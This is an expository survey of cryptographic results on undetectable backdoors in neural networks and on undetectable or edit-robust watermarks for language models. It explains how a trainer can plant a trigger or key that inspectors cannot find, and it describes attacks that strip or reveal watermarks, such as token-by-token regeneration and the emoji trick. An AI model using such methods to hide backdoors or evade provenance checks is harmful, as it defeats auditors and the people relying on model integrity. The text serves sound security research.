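The secret v has only k non-zero coordinates. For example, let d = t = 10,000, k = 100 and θ = 1. Someone who knows v can project the vectors onto it and average the squares, which gives about 2 with the hidden direction and about 1 without it, where the random variation is about 0.014. Someone who doesn't know v faces about 10^242 possible sets of 100 coordinates.

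In the backdoored network, the random first-layer weights have extra variance in such a direction. Moving the input in that direction increases the variance of the ReLU units' inputs, which the key holder can use to raise the network's output.

This assumption rests on the planted clique problem, and the evidence for it is weaker than for the lattice assumption. In a random graph on n nodes, where each pair is linked with probability ½, someone picks k nodes and links all of them to each other. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can detect this when k is well below √n, but this belief about random graphs has no known link to the hardest cases of another problem. An algorithm can also find the planted group by checking all sets of a few times log n nodes, which takes n^(O(log n)) steps, more than polynomial but far less than exponential.

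### Obfuscated models

Both of these constructions depend on a particular kind of network. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* covers any training procedure, provided that the honest trainer obfuscates the finished model before releasing it. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but is hard to understand. The paper uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees only that if two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, their obfuscated versions are computationally indistinguishable.

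The paper proves that if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, every such training pipeline has a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

Obfuscation alone isn't enough to prove this, because an honest classifier and a backdoored one give different outputs on triggers. A standard argument in cryptography gets around the problem with a pseudorandom generator G that doubles the length of its seed. Consider a classifier h with an added check, which changes the output if part of the input is a seed that G maps to a stored string u. The argument has two steps:

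1. Let u be uniformly random. With probability at least 1 − 2^(−n), no seed produces u, so the check never succeeds and the circuit computes the same function as h. Its obfuscated version is then indistinguishable from that of h (padded to the same size).
2. Replace u with G(s) for a random seed s. An algorithm that noticed the replacement would break the generator.

The final circuit has a trigger, s, but its obfuscated version is still indistinguishable from the obfuscated honest classifier.

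This proof always compares the backdoored model with an obfuscated h, which is why Bogdanov and colleagues call the honest models contrived. They add that known obfuscators are far from practical. The 2024 paper had already argued that vendors have good reasons to obfuscate, since a readable model can reveal trade secrets and training data. But a bank that worries about backdoors can insist on an unobfuscated network, and the theorem then no longer guarantees that Snoogle can hide a backdoor in it.

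### Hiding from unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, prove a result of a different kind. The total variation distance between their honest and backdoored models is small, even with all the weights included. No inspector can do much better than guess, however long the inspection takes, and this part of the theorem doesn't assume that any problem is hard. It applies to networks that meet three constraints:

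- The first layer multiplies the input by an m-by-n matrix A with independent bell-curve entries. Here m is much smaller than n, and training never changes A.
- The rest of the network is bi-Lipschitz. If two of its inputs are a distance t apart, the outputs are at least αt and at most βt apart, for some positive constants α and β.
- The inputs are lists of whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

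The first and third constraints have precedents in practice. People use random matrices of this kind to reduce the number of coordinates in data while roughly preserving the distances between data points, and digital data is already discrete.

The second constraint excludes many common networks. Ordinary ReLU units violate it because they map all negative numbers to zero, though "leaky" ReLU units, which multiply negative numbers by a constant such as 0.01, satisfy it. The constraint also forbids later layers from reducing the number of coordinates, which usually rules out classifiers that end in a few class scores, so Bogdanov and colleagues ran their demonstration on a network that outputs embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent an image. The proof needs the constraint to ensure that two inputs with nearly equal outputs have nearly equal values after the first layer.

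The backdoor key is a list z of n entries, each 1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. For every input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

so the network gives almost the same output on x and x + z. Multiples of z work too, as long as the input stays in range, so the change can be large. This isn't a backdoor in the sense of the loan example, because the key holder can't choose the output or reverse a decision. The key only produces different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use them to cause false matches or missed detections in a sensitive system.

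### Why planting favours some matrices

A matrix chosen by an honest trainer also has such vectors z, but the trainer doesn't know any of them. There are 2^n lists of signs, and each entry of Az is typically about √n in size. For any one list, the probability that all m entries are smaller than κ√n in size is roughly κ^m, up to constants. So we expect at least one solution once 2^n × κ^m reaches 1, at about κ = 2^(−n/m).

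A dishonest trainer needs a matrix and one of its solutions. Choosing a random solution z first and then drawing a matrix that fits it gives a slightly different distribution of matrices from the honest one. Suppose only two matrices were possible, one with three solutions and the other with one. An honest trainer picks each matrix half the time. Three of the four matrix-solution pairs contain the first matrix, so the dishonest trainer picks it three quarters of the time. The distance between the two distributions is ¼.

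In general, if N(A) is the number of solutions of A, planting multiplies the probability of A by N(A)/E[N], where E[N] is the average over honest matrices. The total variation distance is therefore

½ × E[ |N/E[N] − 1| ] ≤ ½ × √(E[N²]/E[N]² − 1).

The backdoor is hard to detect if nearly all matrices have about the same number of solutions. In some cryptographic hash functions, every instance has exactly the same number because of algebraic symmetry. Neural networks compute with real numbers and lack this symmetry, so similar inputs have similar outputs and the number of solutions varies.

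To estimate the variation, take two random lists of signs and let ρ be their inner product divided by n. The average of ρ² is 1/n. For small κ, the correlation makes it more likely that both lists are solutions, by a factor of (1 − ρ²)^(−m/2), or about 1 + mρ²/2. Averaging over all pairs gives

E[N²]/E[N]² ≈ 1 + m/(2n),

which suggests a distance of order √(m/n). Most of this comes from nearly perpendicular pairs. Their correlation is tiny, but there are so many of them that they matter more than the similar pairs. The rigorous bound by Bogdanov and colleagues is larger by only a logarithmic factor.

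A simple test that adds up the squares of all the entries of A reaches almost the same advantage. In an honest matrix this sum averages mn, with a standard deviation of √(2mn). Planting nearly removes each row's component along z, which lowers the average by about m. The shift is √(m/(2n)) standard deviations, so the test has an advantage of order √(m/n). This is not negligible, and unlimited computing time could improve it by at most a logarithmic factor.

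For m = 100 and n = 1,000,000, the sum of the squared entries in an honest matrix is about 100,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 14,000, and planting lowers the expected sum by only 100. Ignoring constants, √(m/n) gives an advantage of 0.01, or winning 50.5% of rounds, and the logarithmic factor raises the upper bound to about 0.03. By the 1/ε² rule, an inspector with an advantage of 0.01 needs on the order of 10,000 independently backdoored models for a reliable verdict. This protects a vendor with one customer much better than a vendor with 100,000 customers who each receive a newly trained model.

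The key to a statistically undetectable backdoor can only exploit weaknesses that nearly all honest models share. If every backdoored model had a weakness that no honest model had, an inspector with unlimited computing power could search for it and tell the models apart. Planting the backdoor gives the trainer knowledge of a weakness that would otherwise be infeasible to find.

### Backdoor strength

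Bogdanov and colleagues define backdoor strength as a ratio that compares the key holder with the best efficient outsider. The numerator is the smallest distance that an efficient outsider can achieve between the outputs on two different inputs. The denominator is the largest distance between the outputs on x and x + z, over all inputs x. A strength above 1 means that the key holder, by adding z to any input, can get two outputs closer together than any efficient outsider can.

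Their theorem gives a strength of at least about

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × β/α).

The bound on the outsider does need a hardness assumption, and Bogdanov and colleagues assume that learning with errors is hard. For m = 100 and n = 1,000,000, 2^(n/m) is about 2 × 10^3010 and √(nm) is 10,000, so the strength is about 2 × 10^3006 divided by β/α. Ten layers of leaky ReLU units with slope 0.01 could make β/α as large as 10^20 or more, but dividing by 10^20 still leaves a strength of about 2 × 10^2986.

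The proof assumes arithmetic with enough digits to represent these tiny differences. Standard 32-bit arithmetic is accurate to about one part in ten million, so rounding errors would be much larger than an output difference of 10^(−3000). The strength in a real network would therefore be far smaller than the formula gives.

A small total variation distance doesn't by itself keep outsiders from finding the key. If the distributions are 0.01 apart, an outsider who never succeeds on honest matrices might still succeed on 1% of backdoored ones. Bogdanov and colleagues rule this out by bounding a stricter measure, the Rényi divergence. Their bound implies that an outsider who succeeds with probability p on backdoored models succeeds with probability at least about p² on honest ones. The probability of success on honest models is negligible by assumption, so p is negligible too.

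Bogdanov and colleagues experimented on much smaller networks than the theorem requires. The network for clothing images had a first layer with m = 256 and n = 784, so √(m/n) is 0.57 and the distance bound gives almost no protection. In separate tests on single layers with 100 inputs, the planted solution made the output a few hundred million times smaller than the best solution three search algorithms found. However, honest matrices of that size almost never have solutions this good, so an inspector with unlimited computing power could detect the planting. They leave open whether an efficient inspector could.

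They also criticise the Fourier-feature backdoor of 2022, which by their account has a strength below 1. Someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key holder's, a point they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The formula for the features suggests why. When an input moves a distance r, the average correlation between its old and new feature values is exp(−2π²r²), or about 3 × 10^(−9) at r = 1. After a random step of length 1, the classifier's answer is therefore almost unrelated to its original answer, so a few random steps will probably find an input with a different answer. The theorem, by contrast, allows the key holder a change of length d^ε, which grows with d.

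The undetectability theorem is still correct, but it now implies less about certifying robustness. Suppose an auditor reads the weights and certifies a network only if no input change shorter than some radius can reverse its answers. If the key holder's changes are shorter than that radius, the auditor can't certify the backdoored networks and so, by indistinguishability, can almost never certify the honest ones either. This is a serious limitation only if the honest networks are robust at that radius, and they aren't if random steps of length 1 already reverse their answers.

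### Proving who trained a model

Bogdanov and colleagues point out that an honest trainer could use the same construction to prove that they trained a model. The trainer keeps z secret and reveals it if someone disputes the model's origin. Anyone can then query the model on the all-zeros input and on z, without access to the weights, and check that the two outputs are almost equal. Nobody else can efficiently find a vector that passes the check, even with the full model.

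Revealing z works as a proof only once, because anyone who has seen z can present it as their own. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using a zero-knowledge proof instead, which convinces the verifier that the trainer knows z without revealing it. The proof identifies whoever drew the random matrix, but a different company could have trained the remaining layers. The theorem also covers only the model as released, so it doesn't guarantee that the proof still works after a thief has modified the first layer.

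### Choosing a reference for a pretrained model

All of these proofs specify an honest distribution to compare with:

| Backdoored model | Honest reference | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|
| Random Fourier features | the same training with bell-curve weights in the first layer | worst-case lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU network | the same training with bell-curve weights in the first layer | sparse PCA is hard |
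| Obfuscated network | any honestly trained network after obfuscation | obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
| Network with a compressing first layer | the same training with a bell-curve matrix | none |

A pretrained image classifier has no known reference distribution. Sampling from the honest procedure would require repeating a training run that may involve private data and undocumented choices.

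*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* gets around this by constructing a reference distribution of "clean" classifiers. In its white-box game, the sender draws a classifier from this distribution and hands over either that classifier or a backdoored version of it. The distribution only has to consist of classifiers that perform their task and contain no planted trigger. It doesn't have to match the results of any real training process.

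The paper's reference models are copies of a fixed pretrained classifier with a small amount of Gaussian noise added to some of the weights. The backdoored models have the same kind of noise plus an extra component in a secret sparse direction. The proof reduces sparse PCA to detecting the backdoor by taking vectors that are either pure noise or noise with a hidden direction, rescaling them, and adding them to the pretrained weights. This produces a reference model if the vectors are pure noise and a backdoored model if they contain the hidden direction. A hybrid argument extends the proof from one layer to several. The proof also covers an inspector who has the original weights, since subtracting them leaves a sparse PCA problem.

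The sparse PCA assumption in the paper is only that every efficient algorithm's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, so the conclusion is no stronger. For example, an advantage of 1/log₂ d, where d is the layer width, would satisfy the assumption. That advantage is 0.1 at a width of 1,024 and falls to 0.05 only at a width of about a million.

To defend their reference distribution, the authors prove that each noised model gives the same labels as the original if the original's margins (how far its top score lies above the others) meet a certain condition. A detector that classifies models by their behaviour and calls the original clean must therefore call all the noised models clean. If it also flagged the backdoored models, it would solve sparse PCA, so no efficient detector can classify both groups correctly.

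This argument is valid for detectors that have to accept every well-behaved model, but the bank's detector doesn't have to. Suppose the original classifier is public, and the bank compares the two files and rejects the vendor's model because noise has been added to the weights. This test has no advantage in the game, because it also rejects the noised reference models. But if honest vendors don't add such noise, the test catches every backdoored copy without rejecting any honest vendor's model. The noised models would be a much fairer reference if honest vendors routinely added similar noise for their own reasons.

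The margin condition can't hold for every possible input, because a continuous network that uses more than one label has inputs on the boundary between two labels, where a tiny change in the weights can change the answer. The condition may well hold for realistic inputs, and then the noised models are exactly as accurate as the original on those inputs.

In experiments on image classifiers, the backdoor usually worked and three published detectors did little better than chance, but accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points. If the noise caused the drop, the reference models don't behave like the original classifier, and the argument that a detector must accept them fails. If the hidden component caused it, the backdoored models are less accurate than the reference models, and the bank can detect a gap of several points with a few thousand labelled test images. Such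 a gap at any fixed size is consistent with the asymptotic theorem, which only requires the detector's advantage to vanish as the layers get wider.

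## Watermarked text that cannot be told from ordinary model output

Unlike a pretrained classifier, watermarked text has an obvious honest distribution to compare it with, which is the output of the same language model run without the watermark. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) defines undetectability by this comparison and constructs an undetectable watermark for any language model, assuming only that one-way functions exist.

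### The game for a watermarked model

A watermarking scheme consists of three algorithms. Setup generates a secret key s. Wat takes a prompt and the key and returns a response. Detect takes a text and the key and returns true or false. Detect receives neither the prompt nor the model's probabilities, because someone checking an essay usually doesn't have them.

In the game, the distinguisher D can query two oracles with prompts of its choice, and each prompt may depend on earlier responses. The first oracle is always the original model. The second is also the original model if b = 0, and the watermarked one if b = 1. The scheme is undetectable if, for every efficient D,

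|Pr[D^(Model, Model)(1^n) = 1] − Pr[D^(Model, Wat_s)(1^n) = 1]|

is negligible.

The sender draws the key once and uses it for every query, so the definition covers many texts that share a key. It also lets D compare them with unlimited samples from the unwatermarked model, which a chatbot's users often can't access. However, the guarantee doesn't apply to anyone who can read the software that picks the tokens, because that software contains the key.

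### Soundness, completeness and robustness

A scheme is sound if, for every fixed text, Detect returns true with negligible probability over the choice of key. This protects people who write their own essays. *SoK*, a survey of watermarking by Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), reports that detectors that don't rely on a watermark typically have error rates of at least one in 1,000. At that rate, a university that checks 10,000 honest essays would wrongly accuse about ten students.

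A scheme is complete if Detect recognises watermarked responses, except with negligible probability, whenever the model made enough random choices in writing them. A scheme is robust if Detect still recognises the responses after someone edits them.

Undetectability neither implies nor follows from any of these properties. Suppose the provider leaves the model unchanged and Detect always returns false. This scheme is undetectable and sound, but it is not complete because it never flags the model's output. If Detect always returns true instead, the scheme is undetectable and complete, but it is not sound because it flags all text. Appending a secret 128-bit string to every response is sound and complete, but it is not undetectable because any user can see the string.

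### Hiding one response but not many

The red-green watermark, by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, changes the model's probabilities. At each step, a keyed hash of the preceding tokens divides the vocabulary into green and red tokens, and the software adds a constant δ to the score of every green token. The detector uses the key to count green tokens. Suppose four tokens are equally likely and only one is green. With δ = 2, the green token's weight is multiplied by e² ≈ 7.4, so its probability rises from 25% to 7.4/(7.4 + 3), or about 71%. The same context always favours the same tokens, so a user who repeats a question often enough can notice the bias.

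A distortion-free watermark avoids this bias in any single response. Suppose the model writes one bit at a time, and let p_j be the probability that bit j is 1. The key is a list of random numbers u_1, …, u_L, each uniform between 0 and 1. The software outputs 1 if u_j ≤ p_j, which happens with probability exactly p_j, and 0 otherwise. A single response therefore has exactly the original distribution, and no distinguisher can gain an advantage from it, even with unlimited computing time. But if the same prompt is entered again, the software repeats the response word for word.

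The scheme in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) reduces this problem by arranging the list in a circle and starting each response at a random position. But a list of length N still allows at most N different responses to a prompt. If N = 2,048, sending the same request for a long story a thousand times produces, on average, about 791 different stories, with the first repeat after about 57 requests. The original model would almost never repeat a story.

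Scott Aaronson's watermark computes the secret numbers by applying a pseudorandom function to the last few tokens. *Let Watermarks Speak* (Bai, 2025) explains that the numbers repeat whenever those tokens recur. A distinguisher that can choose its prompts can make the model repeat the same few tokens and then examine what follows. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) distinguishes distortion-freeness, which concerns a single text, from undetectability, which must hold across many queries. It shows that many existing watermarks are detectable.

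### Taking the randomness from the response itself

Christ and colleagues keep the rule that compares u_j with p_j but give each response its own secret numbers. They first convert each token into bits, and 17 bits are enough to number GPT-4's 100,277 tokens. The probability that the first bit is 1 is the total probability of all tokens whose code starts with 1. Each later bit has a conditional probability given the bits already chosen. Sampling the 17 bits in turn picks each token with its original probability.

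Let F_s be a pseudorandom function with secret key s, whose outputs are interpreted as numbers between 0 and 1. If every response had a unique identifier r, the software could use F_s(r, j) as the secret number for bit j. A counter could supply the identifiers, but the provider would have to keep it synchronised across all its servers, and the detector would have to try every value the counter had taken. A long random string could serve as the identifier instead, but the detector wouldn't have the string, and adding it to the text would reveal the watermark.

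The solution is to use the beginning of the response as the identifier. The software keeps a running total of the empirical entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the bits chosen so far. A sequence with probability 1/1,024, for example, has an empirical entropy of 10 bits. The software generates a response as follows:

1. It samples bits from the model with true randomness and adds −log₂ of each chosen bit's probability to the total.
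2. When the total reaches n, it stores the text so far as the opening r.
3. It sets every later bit i to 1 if F_s(r, i) ≤ p_i, and to 0 otherwise.
4. It stops when the model produces the token that ends the response.

If the model's tokens average two bits of entropy each, an opening with n = 128 bits of entropy is about 64 tokens long. Shorter responses contain no watermark.

### Replacing the function with true randomness

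To prove undetectability, we first replace F_s with a truly random function R. The software uses F_s only by querying it, so we can run the whole game, including the model, with an unknown function in its place. If the replacement changed D's output probabilities by more than a negligible amount, we could use D to distinguish F_s from R, which would contradict the pseudorandomness of F_s.

In the game with R, the software samples each response exactly as the original model does until the opening is complete. After that, the numbers R(r, i) determine the bits. If no earlier response had the same opening, R has never received these inputs, so its outputs are new uniform random numbers and each bit is 1 with exactly the probability the original model gives it. The watermarked model can therefore differ from the original only if an opening recurs.

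By the stopping rule, any particular opening has probability at most 2^(−n) under the current prompt. The opening of the t-th response therefore matches one of the t − 1 earlier ones with probability at most (t − 1) × 2^(−n). Over q queries, the probability of any match is at most

q(q − 1)/2 × 2^(−n).

For n = 128 and q = 2^40 (about a trillion queries), this bound is about 2^(−49), or 2 × 10^(−15). D's total advantage is at most this bound plus the advantage it could gain by recognising F_s.

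The bound holds for every prompt because the software measures the opening by its entropy instead of its number of tokens. If the opening were always the first 50 tokens, D could ask the model to copy an earlier response and continue it, and the software would reuse the same secret numbers. When the model copies a text almost with certainty, the copied tokens add almost nothing to the entropy total, so the opening extends past them into text where the next token is uncertain.

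### The detection score

Without the prompt, the detector can't compute the probabilities p_i. It can compute the secret numbers, though, and check whether they match the text. In watermarked text, a 1 appears only when the secret number u is small enough, and a 0 only when it is large enough. The detector gives each bit the score

- ln(1/u) if the bit is 1,
- ln(1/(1 − u)) if the bit is 0.

In unrelated text, u is independent of the bit, so the score has an exponential distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. For a watermarked bit that is 1 with probability p, the average score is

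∫₀^p ln(1/u) du + ∫₀^(1−p) ln(1/u) du

= (p − p ln p) + ((1 − p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − p))

= 1 + ln 2 × H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of the bit. A fair bit has an entropy of 1, so its average score is 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69.

Over 1,000 fair bits, the total averages about 1,693 for watermarked text and 1,000 for unrelated text. The standard deviation for unrelated text is √1,000, or about 32, so the two averages are about 22 standard deviations apart. Suppose the detection threshold is halfway between them, at 1,347. The inequalities that Christ and colleagues use then imply that unrelated text exceeds the threshold with probability below 10^(−21), and that watermarked text falls short of it with probability below 10^(−26).

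Predictable bits contribute much less. If one value has probability 0.99, the average score is only 1.056, so 1,000 such bits raise the total by 56, less than two standard deviations. Most of the 17 bits that encode a token are similarly predictable. With two bits of entropy per token, 200 tokens raise the total by about 277, which is less than five times the standard deviation of about 58 over their 3,400 bits. Shorter codes for common tokens would reduce the noise by reducing the number of predictable bits.

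The detector also has no record of where the opening ends, so it tries every possible opening, computes the secret numbers for the rest of the text, and returns true if any of the totals is high enough. For an opening followed by m bits, Christ and colleagues set the threshold at m + n√m. They prove that the probability of a false alarm on a text of L bits is at most L × (4/5)^n, which is about 4 × 10^(−9) for n = 128 and L = 10,000.

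This threshold is much stricter than the halfway one. With n = 128 and m = 1,000, it is about 5,048, while watermarked text averages 1,693. Even if every bit were fair, the average would not reach the threshold until m was about 34,000. The completeness theorem has a stricter requirement, that the empirical entropy be at least about 5.8 × n√L. For n = 128, a text with one bit of entropy per bit must be about 546,000 bits long to meet it. In practice, a designer could choose the length of the opening and the threshold separately, but the theorem shows that an asymptotic guarantee can fall far short of providing a usable detector.

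Christ and colleagues give a simpler scheme whose entropy requirement doesn't grow with the length of the text. If a response has an empirical entropy above 6n, the software discards it and generates new ones until one also has that much entropy and has an F_s value that starts with b zeros. Detect checks for those zeros. With a random function in place of F_s, this selection doesn't change the distribution of responses, because the function's value on a new text is independent of the text. But with b = 10, each marked response takes about 1,000 attempts on average, and one unrelated text in 1,024 triggers a false alarm.

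Another variant lets the detector find the watermark in an excerpt. Once a marked stretch has enough entropy, the software uses it as the opening for the next stretch. A long enough excerpt then contains both an opening and the marked text that depends on it. The detector has to try every combination of where the opening starts, where it ends and where the marked text ends. A 10,000-bit excerpt has more than 10^11 such combinations.

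### Why predictable text stays unmarked

If a model has only one possible response to a prompt, a watermark would have to change that response. Christ and colleagues extend this to any text with low empirical entropy. A response with empirical entropy at most t has probability at least 2^(−t), so at most 2^t such responses exist. With somewhat more than 2^t queries, a distinguisher can estimate how often each one occurs.

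If the scheme is sound, Detect almost never returns true on the original model's output. So if Detect returned true on a noticeable fraction of watermarked responses in this group, some of them would occur more often than in the original model, and the estimates would show it. This comparison is infeasible for t = 100, but for t = 20 it covers only about a million responses. Every sound and undetectable scheme must therefore leave nearly all low-entropy responses unmarked.

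The average entropy of a model's responses doesn't determine whether a watermark will work. A model that stops immediately 99% of the time and otherwise outputs 100,000 random bits has an average entropy of more than 1,000 bits, yet no sound and undetectable scheme can mark noticeably more than 1% of its responses. The definition of completeness therefore refers to the empirical entropy of the particular response.

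The entropy requirement also gives users a way to obtain unmarked text. If the interface lets users specify how a response begins, a user can request a response, keep only its first token, submit that token as the beginning of the next response, and continue one token at a time. If the watermark is undetectable, each token must have almost exactly the distribution it would have without the watermark. The finished text does too, so by soundness Detect won't flag it. This attack removes every undetectable watermark but is expensive. Christ and colleagues estimated that at GPT-4's 2023 prices, an 8,000-token text would cost about $960 this way instead of $0.48.

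### A distinguisher with unlimited time

A distinguisher with unlimited computing time and enough queries can detect any watermark that is sound and marks a noticeable fraction of responses. Suppose the key has K bits and Detect recognises a fraction ε of the watermarked responses to some prompt. The distinguisher collects 10K/ε² responses to that prompt from each oracle and runs Detect on all of them with each of the 2^K possible keys. If the second oracle is watermarked, Detect with the correct key will usually accept many more responses from the second oracle than from the first. It is very unlikely that any key will produce such a large difference if both oracles are the original model.

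For K = 128 and ε = ½, this test needs only 10,240 responses, but it has to try 2^128 keys. An unlimited distinguisher can likewise recognise the outputs of a pseudorandom generator by trying every seed. Preventing such an attack on the watermark requires a key that is long compared with the number of queries. Using each number in a secret list only once would leave the output distribution exactly unchanged, but the list would have to be as long as all the text the model will ever produce.

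### Output quality

An undetectable watermark doesn't reduce the quality of the text under any efficient measure because, as argued earlier, testable properties carry over between indistinguishable distributions. Publishing the key would make the watermark detectable, but the text would keep its quality under every efficient measure that doesn't depend on the key.

The guarantee also covers qualities that appear only across several responses, such as variety. A distortion-free watermark does not guarantee these. If it uses a list of 256 secret numbers, a writer who requests 1,000 story openings would receive only about 251 different ones. Each opening could be as good on its own as one without the watermark, so a benchmark that grades responses one at a time could easily miss the repetition.

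### Finding watermarks with queries

Many proposed watermarks have no proof of undetectability. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović et al., 2024) presents statistical tests for three families of them. The tester can send prompts and read responses, but has no access to the model's probabilities, its settings or an unwatermarked copy.

To test for a red-green watermark, Gloaguen and colleagues ask the model to complete a sentence with a random choice from four fruits. The sentence starts with a phrase such as "I bought" and ends with a digit repeated several times. They use ten phrases and nine digits, and collect 100 answers for each combination. In a red-green model, the repeated digit determines which fruits are green, so the model's choices change with the digit in the same way for all ten phrases. To calculate a p-value, they shuffle the table of results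 10,000 times and count how often a shuffled table shows a pattern at least as strong as the original.

The test for schemes with a fixed list of secret numbers checks for a lack of variety in the model's responses. It submits the prompt "This is the story of" 1,000 times and counts the distinct 50-token responses.

A third family stores earlier contexts and switches the watermark off when one recurs, so that repeated contexts don't reveal a bias. The test exploits this memory by having the model copy an unusual string and then choose between two fruits. With the string in memory, the model chooses with its original probabilities. The tester then repeats the question with the memory cleared each time, by waiting or by switching accounts. A difference between the two sets of answers indicates a watermark.

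| Watermark | Queries | Median p-value on Mistral 7B | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green | about 9,000 | 0.000 | under $3 |
| Fixed list of 256 numbers | 1,000 | 4 × 10^(−105) | under $0.30 |
| Fixed list of 2,048 numbers | 1,000 | 2 × 10^(−6) | under $0.30 |
| Memory of earlier contexts | 150 | between 6 × 10^(−27) and 0.002 | under $0.10 |

Across seven open models, the median p-value fell below 0.05 only when the model had a watermark from the family the test targets. The tests missed some watermarks. On Qwen2 7B, the red-green test gave median p-values of 0.117 and 0.179 for two of the eight settings. On Llama 2 13B, the memory test detected one watermark in only 56% of runs.

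Gloaguen and colleagues also ran all three tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro and found no evidence of a watermark, with p-values between 0.135 and 0.998. The models may still have had one, because these tests could miss a watermark from another family, and no efficient test would find an undetectable one.

Google DeepMind later deployed a watermark called SynthID-Text in the Gemini website and app. The company claims that it can be configured so that a single response keeps the model's original distribution, but this distortion-free guarantee doesn't imply undetectability across many queries. SynthID-Text uses a new sampling method, but its choices still depend on a hash of the recent context, so Gloaguen and colleagues could apply their red-green test. On the open model Gemma 7B, the test's median p-value over 100 runs was 0.000. The tester has to repeat the digit exactly as many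 times as the watermark's context is long, and a separate test can estimate that length. Gloaguen and colleagues found no sign of SynthID-Text in the Gemini 1.5 Flash API, which agrees with Google DeepMind's statements about where the watermark is in use. They did not test the website, where they would have had to collect responses by hand.

Simple attempts to hide these watermarks had mixed results. When Gloaguen and colleagues switched the watermark off for every second query on Llama 3 8B, the tests for red-green and fixed-list schemes still found it easily. Switching it off for a random 5% of tokens worked better against the variety test. Only 8% of 50-token responses then follow the secret numbers throughout, so exact repeats become rare. The median p-value rose to 0.65 for the list of 2,048 numbers but was still 0.0007 for the list of 256.

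Gloaguen and colleagues consider the scheme by Christ and colleagues a promising starting point but not yet practical. They modified Aaronson's watermark to use similar ideas about entropy, which made it harder to find with queries but also weakened the signal for the owner's detector. Wang and Shang also call the existing undetectable schemes impractical, and they point out that the one by Christ and colleagues doesn't survive edits. They propose two schemes. One is designed for practical use and gives far more varied responses than a fixed list of the same length. The other is theoretical and is provably undetectable if a sparse version of learning parity with noise is hard.

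## Watermarks that survive editing: pseudorandom codes and their assumptions

The undetectable watermark in the previous section derives its secret numbers from the opening of the response, so changing one token there gives the detector the wrong numbers for the rest of the text. If the opening is 64 tokens long and someone replaces each token with probability 5%, the opening stays intact with probability 0.95^64, or about 4%.

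Using a shorter context helps only a little. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) describes a scheme that computes each secret bit from the ℓ bits before it. One wrong bit also makes the next ℓ comparisons unreliable, so the error rate must stay well below 1/ℓ. Reducing ℓ allows more errors, but contexts repeat sooner. After about 2^(ℓ/2) responses, two are likely to share a context, and a correlation between them reveals the watermark. When ℓ = 10, this can happen within a few dozen responses. Repeats are very rare when ℓ = 128, but the scheme then tolerates errors only in well under 1% of the bits.

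A user can also destroy all the contexts at once by asking the model to put an emoji after every word and then deleting the emojis. A designer can defend against this regular pattern by leaving every other token out of the context. Christ and Gunn know of no such defence for schemes of this type if the model inserts the emojis at random places.

Watermarks that use a fixed list of secret numbers survive edits much better because the detector can line up the edited text with the list, but the watermarked model's responses repeat. Adding more lists makes repeats rarer but increases the detector's running time proportionally. If the detector is efficient, there are few enough lists that an efficient distinguisher can detect the repetition.

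### Codewords that look random

Christ and Gunn's solution is to use a new random-looking seed for every response and hide the same structure in all the seeds. The seeds come from a pseudorandom error-correcting code, or pseudorandom code for short. It consists of a key generator, an encoder that returns a new n-bit string (a codeword) each time, and a decoder that uses a secret key to recognise codewords. The code has to meet three conditions:

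- Pseudorandomness: without the decoding key, no efficient distinguisher can tell the encoder from an oracle that returns a new uniformly random string for every query, except with negligible advantage.
- Robustness: the decoder still recognises a codeword after a limited amount of damage, except with negligible probability.
- Soundness: the decoder rejects any fixed string, except with negligible probability over the choice of key.

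Pseudorandomness and robustness are hard to combine. For example, repeating every bit three times lets a decoder correct errors, but anyone can see the repetition. Combining the repeated bits with a secret random string would hide the pattern, but each codeword would need a new string, and the detector wouldn't know which one to use.

The software again writes the watermarked text one bit at a time. Let p be the probability that the model's next bit is 1, and let x be the next bit of the codeword.

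- If p ≤ ½, the software outputs 1 with probability 2p when x = 1, and always outputs 0 when x = 0.
- If p > ½, it always outputs 1 when x = 1, and outputs 1 with probability 2p − 1 when x = 0.

For a uniformly random x, the output is 1 with probability exactly p. It equals x with probability ½ + min(p, 1 − p), which is 100% for p = 0.5, 80% for p = 0.3 and 51% for p = 0.01. The detector can therefore treat the text as a damaged copy of the codeword. Edits damage it further, and the watermark survives if the code can tolerate the combined damage.

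The proof of undetectability is a short reduction. Suppose D distinguishes the watermarked model from the original with advantage ε. Given an oracle that returns either codewords or uniformly random strings, we run D and answer each of its queries by running the model, using a new string from the oracle as the seed. Random strings produce exactly the original model's distribution, and codewords produce the watermarked one. D therefore distinguishes codewords from random strings with the same advantage ε.

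Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues (2024), in *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes*, point out that a robust undetectable watermark also requires a pseudorandom code. If someone can undetectably and robustly watermark a model that outputs random bits, each response is a pseudorandom string that the detector recognises even after errors, and is therefore a codeword of a pseudorandom code.

### Hidden parity checks

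Christ and Gunn build their code from parity checks. A parity check is a set of t positions, and a string satisfies it if those positions contain an even number of 1s. If two strings satisfy a check, so does their bitwise exclusive-or. The code works as follows:

1. The key generator picks r random checks with t positions each, which form the secret key. It then picks g random n-bit strings that satisfy all the checks, and a uniformly random string z. The g strings and z form the encoding key.
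2. The encoder takes the exclusive-or of a random subset of the g strings, flips each bit independently with probability η, and combines the result with z.
3. The decoder removes z and counts the checks that the string satisfies. It reports a codeword if the fraction is above ½ + r^(−1/4).

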